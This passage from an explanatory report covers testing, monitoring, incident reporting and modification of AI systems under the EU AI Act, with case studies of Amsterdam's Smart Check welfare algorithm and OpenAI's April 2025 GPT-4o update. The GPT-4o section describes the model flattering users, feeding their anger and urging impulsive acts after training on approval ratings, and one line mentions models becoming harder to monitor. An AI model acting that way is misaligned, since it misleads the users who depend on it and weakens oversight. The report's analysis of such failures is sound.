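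3. A member of staff judges the same case without seeing the score.
4. The deployer finds out which cases really needed attention, including some that neither the system nor the person had flagged.
5. It compares the two sets of judgements, overall and for each group.

The third step makes the comparison fair. If caseworkers see the score first, they may agree with it only because they trust it. A further trial can then show how staff behave when they see the scores.

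The fourth step is often the hardest because finding errors that both the system and the caseworker missed requires investigating some applicants whom nobody suspects.

Pilots also tend to be small. Suppose that 48 of 1,600 applications are fraudulent. The system catches 29 and the caseworkers catch 24, so the system looks better. If 14 cases appear in both counts, the system caught 15 that the caseworkers missed, and the caseworkers caught 10 that the system missed. Even if the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. Comparing women with men, or Dutch with foreign applicants, would leave fewer cases in each group.

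### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Amsterdam ran a pilot of this kind on Smart Check, an algorithm for welfare applications. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city was both provider and deployer, so it didn't have the usual difficulty of passing information between the two.

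Amsterdam also had reason to be careful. A national algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. In Amsterdam, caseworkers decided which new applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. Applicants under investigation might also wait longer for their money. In more than half of these investigations, the city found nothing wrong.

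The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first selection from caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. In one document, it predicted that the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic added to a score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

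In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality out of the inputs had not prevented the bias against non-Western applicants. The team also examined the caseworkers' past choices, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

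The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging people at equal rates across groups. To achieve this, it reweighted the training data so that errors by applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less and errors by those with a Western nationality counted for more. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

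Amsterdam had done a lot more than Rotterdam or France's family benefits agency. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that neither had ever tested its own fraud model for bias. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a government entry on Smart Check, lists a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment, and describes training staff not to trust the model too much. On paper, the city had already met most of the requirements that Article 27 will impose.

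### The Participation Council objects

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, which first heard about it in autumn 2021, did not approve. This 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others advises the city on behalf of people on welfare. After the council criticized the plan, the city cut the number of characteristics and dropped age.

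In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that the system affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) said that the council had provided "valuable input". That is true of the changes to the model, but it leaves out the council's main advice, which was to end the experiment.

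### What the pilot found

The pilot began in spring 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check scored each one while a caseworker also reviewed it. The Pulitzer Center account reports that the model flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking out those that deserved investigation. It was also biased again, but in the other direction, and was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The reporters found that it also wrongly flagged people with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

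Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research about the city, gives a more favourable summary. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks, because a higher rate of wrong flags for women in a pilot of this size could be due to chance. The project manager said the city could not be certain that the model was not discriminating.

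The two accounts of the system's performance cannot both be right unless they use different measures. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they had several versions of the model and tested it on real data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing the applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. It then published its code and method. The register entry does not resolve the disagreement, because it still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do, although it also lists the system as out of use.

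Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Chance is one possibility. Another is that the 3,400 training cases were all applications that somebody had already considered suspicious, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of correct applications with untidy paperwork and 5% of those with tidy paperwork, whatever the applicant's nationality:

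| | Share with untidy paperwork | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Past investigations, Dutch | 50% | 17.5% |
| Past investigations, non-Dutch | 50% | 17.5% |
| All applicants, Dutch | 40% | 15% |
| All applicants, non-Dutch | 20% | 10% |

The model looks perfectly fair in the old files because caseworkers had picked out untidy applications from both groups. Among all applicants, the same model wrongly flags Dutch people one and a half times as often as the other group. Reweighting the old files could not have revealed this difference, so the city needed to test the model on applications that nobody had preselected.

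### Did the process work?

In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The pilot can be seen as a success because the city tried the system on a limited number of people, found that it did not perform as earlier tests had led it to expect, and gave it up. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had liked the project because the city wanted to see whether the idea worked instead of assuming that it would. But he and others on the team did not think the results were a reason to scrap the system, and wanted about another year to improve it. A politician had to decide that the results were bad enough to stop. If the city had agreed on a limit in advance, that decision would have depended less on who held the post.

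The Participation Council objected that it was disproportionate to score every applicant to find the 3% who commit fraud. A good pilot would not have resolved this objection, because if the scoring is disproportionate, making it more accurate does not change that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it was wrong to judge people by data on others' past behaviour. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, complained that the city council heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. If the city had asked ENNHRI's zero questions, this argument would have taken place in 2019, before the city had spent the money.

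The city could reply that it was already checking every application, and that Smart Check would only have changed who made the first selection. That is a fair point about the scoring, but it does not explain why the people most affected had so little influence on the decision. The 3% figure also covers only fraud, while the system screened for all serious errors, including honest mistakes that could leave people in debt.

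Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Neither side had solved this problem. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that applicants may find it harder to argue with a score than with a person, and a welfare advocate in Amsterdam feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls". That is a reason to be cautious about algorithms, but it does not help the women whom caseworkers wrongly select. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists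 published their account.

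## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing a system after release

Amsterdam found the faults in Smart Check during its pilot. A system that passes its pilot can become unsafe later, even if the software doesn't change, because the tests covered only the people and conditions of that time.

### Four ways a tested system can go wrong

"Drift" refers to changes after release that make a model's training and test data a poor guide to its current work. In data drift, the mix of people the system serves changes. Suppose the triage tool gives too low a priority to 1% of time-critical patients under 80 and 6% of those aged 80 or over. If a fifth of time-critical patients are in the older group, the overall error rate is 2%. If several care homes then open nearby and the older group's share rises to two-fifths, the error rate rises to 3%, even though the tool would rank any given patient as before.

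In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. A new virus, for example, might lower people's oxygen long before they feel breathless. The tool learned from records in which patients who could talk comfortably were rarely in danger, so it would give some very ill people a low rank. More data from before the virus would not correct this, whereas more records of older patients would help with the care homes. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training chapter on data protection, gives the example of a university that starts teaching many courses in Chinese. A system that predicts students' results without considering language may then overrate a good mathematician who cannot follow the lectures.

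Users also find new uses for a system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. Growth in an existing use can also be a problem, since an error rate that is tolerable at a thousand outputs a day may not be tolerable at a million.

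Finally, the provider can change the system itself, and an update that fixes one fault may introduce another.

### What Article 72 requires

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses the data to check that the system still meets the AI Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk.

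Deployers may supply the data, and Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A provider that wants to know which patients deteriorated in the waiting room should therefore request that information in the instructions, and preferably in the contract too. Article 72 does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so providers may learn least about systems whose mistakes are especially hard for outsiders to discover.

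The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, to give providers more flexibility. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish them, which could leave providers only three months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

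The 2026 amendment postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. But until the postponed rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, there seem to be no systems that these duties cover.

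The grace period for older systems ends when their design changes significantly. This also gives a company a reason not to retrain an old model for an older population, even when it should.

### How long a rise in errors can go unnoticed

Suppose a hospital wants to detect the rise from 2% to 3% caused by the care homes. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. With $p_0$ as the old error rate and $p_1$ as the new one, the number of cases it needs is

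$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}400$$

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, which means the hospital would still miss the change one time in five. The check can use only cases whose outcome is known. At 100 such cases a week, it takes 14 weeks. In that time, the tool ranks about 14 more patients too low than it would have at the old rate.

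The example hospital sees only 800 time-critical patients a year, so it would need 21 months to collect enough cases. Ten such hospitals sharing their results would need about nine weeks, which is a good reason for the provider to collect the data. Larger changes can be detected with fewer cases, about 390 for a rise from 2% to 4%.

A hospital with 100 cases a week could react faster by raising an alarm in any week with five or more errors. If the error rate rose to 3%, the alarm would go off after about five and a half weeks on average. But it would also go off two or three times a year when nothing had changed, and staff who have investigated several false alarms may check the next one less carefully.

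Monitoring the inputs can be much quicker, because it does not require known outcomes. The hospital sees about 770 patients a week. If the share aged 80 or over doubles from 10% to 20%, the weekly number rises from 77 to 154, far more than chance would explain. The hospital could then recheck the tool on those patients straight away. Monitoring the inputs would not work for the virus, since the new patients might look like the usual people with coughs.

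### Harms that leave no record

An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. If its hiring tool starts turning away good applicants from one group, the employer may see nothing wrong in its figures. The figures may even improve if the tool has become stricter and fewer hires turn out badly. The rejected applicants are unlikely to complain, because each sees only one rejection and may not know that software was involved.

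The employer can use indirect checks. It could track the share of each group that reaches the shortlist, although this share can also change because the applicants change. It could regularly submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, but this detects only the kinds of bias somebody thought to test. Or it could interview a few randomly chosen applicants the tool rejected. This costs money, but it is the only check of the three that provides some of the missing outcomes for rejected applicants.

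*Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* recommends combining automatic logs with close study of individual cases and conversations with the people affected. The conversations may be the most useful for identifying harm to people's rights, because a log will not show that a claimant stopped applying for benefits after an unexplained investigation.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 deals with harm that somebody has noticed. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. The provider must report it to the authorities of the country where it happened, as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

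| What happened | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Read literally, this rule restricts investigations, not emergency repairs, so the provider could probably restore an older version at once, but it should keep a copy of the faulty one.

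If the triage tool counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires its maker to report only breaches of rights. The maker reports deaths and injuries through the system for medical devices. If a patient dies after the tool ranks them low because they had no interpreter, the maker might therefore have to file two reports, one under each law.

The incident rules are also poorly suited to the slow changes described above. When the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, each of the 14 extra mistakes looks like the kind the tool has always made. If a patient dies, staff may blame the crowded waiting room, perhaps rightly, and no one has to report the death as an AI incident unless someone suspects the AI.

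Article 73 of the AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft and a reporting form until 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

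Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this duty covered the break-in at Hugging Face but that future incidents may fall outside it. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the break-in. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

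### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a faulty update that passed its tests. The update made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, flatter people and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The model also encouraged users' doubts and anger, and urged some to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

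The cause was probably a combination of changes. In one stage of training, the model writes answers and OpenAI rewards those that score well on several measures, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

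Before release, the new version generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. Those users seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered deliberate misuse, and no test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

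Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the flattery. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the model without exposing the flattery.

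The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI corrected the fault quickly by the standards of most products, but the fault was also easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations on a service with hundreds of millions of users. A rare fault, or one that users enjoyed, could have lasted much longer. OpenAI did not publish how often the model flattered people before and after the update, or how many people were harmed, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the fault was during those few days.

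Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle.

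Giving testers' impressions more weight seems sensible, but one bad release is little evidence of how much. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If most updates prompt such false alarms, the company will either delay many good ones or go back to ignoring the testers. Recording testers' warnings and what happened afterwards would show how reliable the warnings are.

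### Staged release, rollback and withdrawal

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a few users first and widens access only if the results are good. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day and an update causes a dangerous reply once in a million. A full release would produce about 100 such replies a day, whereas a release to 1% of users would produce about one. But there is a 37% chance that the smaller release would produce none on a given day, and if one does occur, somebody still has to recognise it. OpenAI's small trial initially limited how many people used the flattering model, but the company was not measuring flattery.

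Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that small trials may also create a legal problem. Companies let the public compare unreleased models on special websites, run A/B tests and give selected customers early access. The Act's research exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether these trials count as real-world testing. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models seem to have none. Companies might run fewer trials if each one brought the full set of duties, but if none did, a company could keep a widely used model in "testing" for a long time.

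Rollback means restoring the previous version of a system. The provider has to keep that version working, and the deployer has to deal with what the faulty version has already done. A hospital that rolls back its triage tool, for example, must also rerank everyone in the waiting room. Rollback doesn't help against drift, because the previous version was trained on even older data. If drift makes the tool unreliable for some patients, the hospital could have nurses rank those patients by hand. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* suggests a similar manual approach for a university whose forecasts fail for a small group of students.

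If no fix works, someone has to take the system out of use. Under the Act, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that organisations already have. Deployers must suspend use of such a system if they have reason to think it endangers people even when staff follow the instructions. Authorities can also order a recall.

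Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, change or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, some of which it may not know about. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but they can keep running the old one. If it releases the weights to only 1% of the public, it cannot count on those people not to share them. The company can offer the model through its own website for a few months before publishing the weights, which gives it time to find common faults. However, attackers will later be able to do things to the downloaded model that the website prevented.

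The 2026 amendment allows for this limitation in its rules on AI that makes sexual images without consent. When people get around a provider's safeguards, the provider must take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the amendment gives open-source release as the example. This is realistic, but it lets a provider reduce its later duties by giving up control at the start.

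Open weights do have one advantage for a careful deployer, who can decide when to change the model. A hospital that runs its own copy, for example, will not find that the model's behaviour changed overnight.

### When an update counts as a new system

Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act treats the modified system as new, so it needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider. EU product guidance suggests that they need not repeat tests of parts that the change does not affect.

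Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. He considers the first change below likely to be substantial and leaves the others open, so the remaining answers are tentative:

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, with attendance records and analysis of videos | Probably, because the purpose, data and functions all change |
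| It uses the tool for every job it advertises | Unclear, because the type of use is the same but the jobs differ |
| It retrains the tool each year on recent applications | Probably not, if the assessment covered retraining and the results stay within its limits |
| It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, because the risks may change although the software does not |
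| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool | Depends on whether the assessment allowed for a replacement |

A retailer that makes the first change may have to prove that the tool meets accuracy and data quality requirements without having seen the vendor's training data.

The answers depend heavily on the first assessment, so a provider can save itself work by describing a wide range of future changes there. A provider that does this honestly has to think ahead. But a plan that simply allows "improvements to the model" would cover almost any change, so it wouldn't protect anyone.

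The rule also applies to each system separately. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software to score each patient's risk before an operation. A second system, from another company, uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. The first company releases a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. Some of them may move from "high" to "medium" risk, and the second system then gives them less sensitive alarms, although nobody tested it with the new scores. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the patients may be less safe. The companies could catch this through Article 72's requirement to study interactions with other systems, provided one of them knows that the hospital uses the other's product.

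The rule is even harder to apply to general-purpose assistants, because most never had a conformity assessment to compare a change with. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a high-risk system, so the rule would not have required a new assessment after the April 2025 update.

The AI Office was preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that they include lists of changes that do and do not count, modelled on existing guidance for medical software. His paper comes from a research centre that receives support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would welcome predictable rules. Clear examples would help hospitals and retailers at least as much, though.

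### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The United States has a more developed method for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

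A plan has three parts. For a version of the triage tool sold in America, they might look like this:

1. **Description of the changes.** The company will retrain the model once a year on records from hospitals that use it. It will not add new inputs or extend the tool to children.
2. **Method for making and testing them.** Each new version must make no more than 12 errors on 1,000 time-critical patients from the past year, and the company will check patients aged 80 or over separately. If a version fails, hospitals keep the old one.
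3. **Assessment of their effects.** Recent records may reflect nurses' habit of agreeing with the tool, so experienced clinicians will relabel a sample before training.

This plan would work well for the care homes, because the company could retrain the model for older patients without waiting for another review. It might not be enough for the virus, because the company would need a new authorisation if recognising the disease required a blood test that the tool does not use.

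The AI Act allows something similar. Article 43(4) exempts a system that keeps learning from a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, including hiring tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves and would therefore approve their own plans.

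A plan can also let quality slip gradually. If it lets each new version have an error rate up to half a percentage point higher than the last, to allow for chance, four updates could raise the tool's error rate from 2% to 4% without any of them violating the plan. The company can prevent this by comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version, using data from recent patients.

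## How one process can fit very different applications

Under the FDA's change control plans, manufacturers choose their own tests but must write them down before they change anything. AI risk management in general could work the same way, with a few requirements for every system and many details that depend on the system. Without the shared requirements, organizations could use the flexibility to do less.

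### What varies and what stays fixed

The depth, metrics and thresholds of an assessment can reasonably vary, as can the choice of assessor and the frequency of checks. A company that sells software for reading lung scans needs a test on hundreds of confirmed cancers and usually an independent assessor. A company that ranks applicants for shop jobs may assess itself under the AI Act, and has more reason to measure unequal treatment. A bank has to wait months to learn whether borrowers repay, whereas the maker of a chatbot can examine new conversations every day.

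Every provider should still keep a written record, set its criteria before testing, and name a person responsible for the result. The European Commission's edition of Article 9 requires the first two but does not mention a responsible person.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow this voluntary code for general-purpose models must allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing the process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A small software firm does not need a separate department for each responsibility, but a hospital that notices the firm's software missing heart attacks should know whom to contact.

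### Four applications compared

The table applies one process to four kinds of product. The entries are illustrations, and a real assessment would contain many more.

| Application | Main harm | Most useful data check | Decisive test | Deployment question | Monitoring signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology device that looks for lung cancer | A missed or late diagnosis | Did later diagnoses confirm the labels, for all the scanners that buyers use? | Do radiologists find more cancers with it than without it? | Who reads the scans it marks as clear? | Cancers that turn up later in patients it had cleared |
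| Hiring tool built on a language model | Unjustified rejection of people from one group | Do the test CVs cover applicants' real languages and formats? | Does the score change when only the name or another irrelevant detail changes? | Do recruiters ever look below the shortlist? | Shortlist rates by group, and shifts in scores after a model update |
| Credit model | Refusing people who would repay, or lending to people who cannot | What happened to applicants whom the bank refused in the past? | Do predicted and actual defaults match in later loans, for each group? | Can a refused applicant get an explanation and a fresh review? | Defaults above the forecast, and changes in refusals by group |
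| General-purpose assistant | Depends on the use, from bad medical advice to help with a cyberattack | What dangerous material did the developer remove, and which languages and subjects are thin? | How often does it fail in each family of uses, including under deliberate attack? | What will this organisation use it for, and which tools can it operate? | New kinds of use, and failures within each family |

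The credit model's data problem resembles the one with rejected job applicants. A bank has no repayment records for people it refused, so a model trained on its past loans may be least reliable for them. The bank could lend small amounts to some applicants just below the cut-off and see who repays, although it would lose money on some of those loans.

The hiring row draws on a November 2026 paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, a group of academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They consider a company that builds hiring software around another firm's language model without training the model further. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into numbers that a computer can compare, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

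Punzi and colleagues break the Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Some are about the test data, such as how the company checked its translations of CVs or chose the people who labelled them. Others are about which features of an applicant the company assumes will predict good work. The company can answer those by removing a piece of information from the CVs, such as the name of a university, and seeing how much the scores change.

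A version of that test shows why hiring tools need their own metrics. Suppose a company makes 2,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 60 pairs only the man's version reaches the shortlist, and in 20 only the woman's does. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. A test of overall accuracy might miss the problem, because the name changed the outcome in only 4% of pairs.

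The company also has to notice when its supplier changes the language model, since an update could suddenly alter applicants' scores. The evidence that Punzi and colleagues suggest collecting includes records of model versions, fallback procedures and automatic alerts when differences between groups exceed a limit.

Some of the 488 questions may be impossible to answer. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model has to give the hiring company only a high-level description of the model, its development and its data. Details of training methods and design choices go to the AI Office and national authorities. The Act leaves the two companies to settle further access by contract, but a small hiring firm has little bargaining power against a large AI developer, and the AI Office had not published its voluntary model terms when the paper came out. The hiring company remains legally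 responsible for the finished system. It can change the names on CVs and compare the scores, but it may be unable to find the cause of any difference.

Punzi and colleagues developed the checklist with a bank's developers and compliance staff, but without job applicants or civil-society groups. They have not yet studied whether companies that use it build fairer tools.

### Why general-purpose models strain the scheme

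Article 9 ties metrics and thresholds to a system's intended purpose. A hiring tool has a specific purpose, so its maker can decide what counts as a representative test. A general-purpose assistant may draft a love letter, explain a blood test and repair a database within an hour, so no single sample of tasks represents all its uses.

Its developer can instead group uses into families, such as medical questions or work on software, and test each family. This leaves much less evidence for each family. If a system passes 30,000 independent tests for a single purpose without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.01% on its failure rate. If the developer divides those tests equally among 100 families, each gets 300, and the limit for each family is 1%.

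Pooling the tests gives a more impressive number but can hide poor results in one family of tests. Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations concern medicines, and it gives dangerous answers in 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, but someone who asks about medicines faces fifty times that risk.

The list of families also goes out of date, as it did when people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. Developers therefore need to watch for new uses as well as failures in known ones.

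### A method for families of uses

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose a way to organise this work for risks to rights. One of their examples is a language model that generates legal texts. The assessor would proceed roughly as follows:

1. State the general purpose, here the writing of legal texts.
2. Divide it into families of use, such as judges' decisions and the drafting of laws.
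3. List the scenarios in each family. For judges' decisions, these could be summarising documents, finding earlier cases and predicting judgments.
4. Describe the features of each scenario, such as what data the model receives.
5. Identify the legal obligations and fundamental rights involved.
6. Decide whether the scenario promotes or demotes each right, meaning that it helps or hinders people in enjoying it.
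7. Rank the rights where they conflict, and work out which ones the scenario upholds.

The ranking can differ between scenarios. For example, health may rank above data protection when a patient's life is in danger. The ranking can also change with new evidence, so if a court's tool turns out to be biased, an earlier conclusion that its benefits justified its use no longer holds. The approach is much like the proportionality test, but the assessor applies it to each imagined use before anyone has complained.

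Ferrigno and colleagues then turn the result into a score. If a scenario involves $y$ ranked rights, the right in position $x$ has a weight of $y/x$, so the first of four counts four times as much as the last:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{upheld rights}} \frac{y}{x} \;-\; \sum_{\text{demoted rights}} \frac{y}{x}$$

The model's total score is the sum of its scores across all scenarios. Legal risk, as the paper defines it, is lowest when the provider designs the model for the set of uses with the highest total. Because the scores are simply added, the provider in effect keeps the scenarios with positive scores and drops those with negative ones.

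The listing of families and scenarios looks more useful than the score. In one of their examples, a provider facing a deadly pandemic trains an AI system on patients' records without consent. Privacy ranks first and public health second. The system demotes privacy, so their rules favour public health as the right to uphold. The score is 2/2 − 2/1 = −1, which suggests dropping the use. Now suppose the assessor adds two lower-ranked rights that do not conflict with public health and that the use does not demote. By the same rules the system upholds those too, and the score becomes

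$$\frac{4}{2} + \frac{4}{3} + \frac{4}{4} - \frac{4}{1} \approx 0.33$$

The provider would now keep the use, although nothing about the system or its effect on patients has changed. A company could improve its score just by making a longer list.

The score also leaves out how many people a use affects and how likely the harm is. Ferrigno and colleagues discuss likelihood and severity elsewhere in the paper, borrowing from methods for assessing climate risk, but include neither in the formula. They present their work as a conceptual framework and leave the full formal model and the algorithms for later. They have not applied the framework to a real system, which would still require someone to rank the rights.

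A provider may also be unable to limit a general-purpose model to the uses on which it scored well. For example, a provider can leave judgment prediction out of a specialised legal product, but it cannot easily stop a judge from pasting a case into an ordinary chatbot and asking who should win.

### How the AI Act leaves room

A provider of radiology software and a provider of hiring software can both follow Article 9 and do quite different work, partly because the article uses the word "appropriate" nine times. The word loosens some duties. For example, providers must offer deployers training only "where appropriate". It adjusts the duty to test without removing it, since providers test "as appropriate" during development but "in any event" before release.

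Under Article 9(10), the maker of a radiology device can add checks for bias to the risk file that medical-device law already requires. No comparable product-safety law covers hiring software, so its maker will probably have to create a risk file from scratch.

The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council makes the Act more flexible. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that providers can skip the duplicated requirements. These exemptions must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must also publish guidelines on merging the two sets of procedures by 1 August 2027. Machinery will be covered almost entirely by its own sector law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

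Another change extends simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. This adjusts the amount of work to the size of the company, which can be a poor guide to risk, since a company of twenty people can write a hiring tool that screens a million applicants.

### What the European standards add

The EU relies on technical standards to define what "appropriate" means in practice. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

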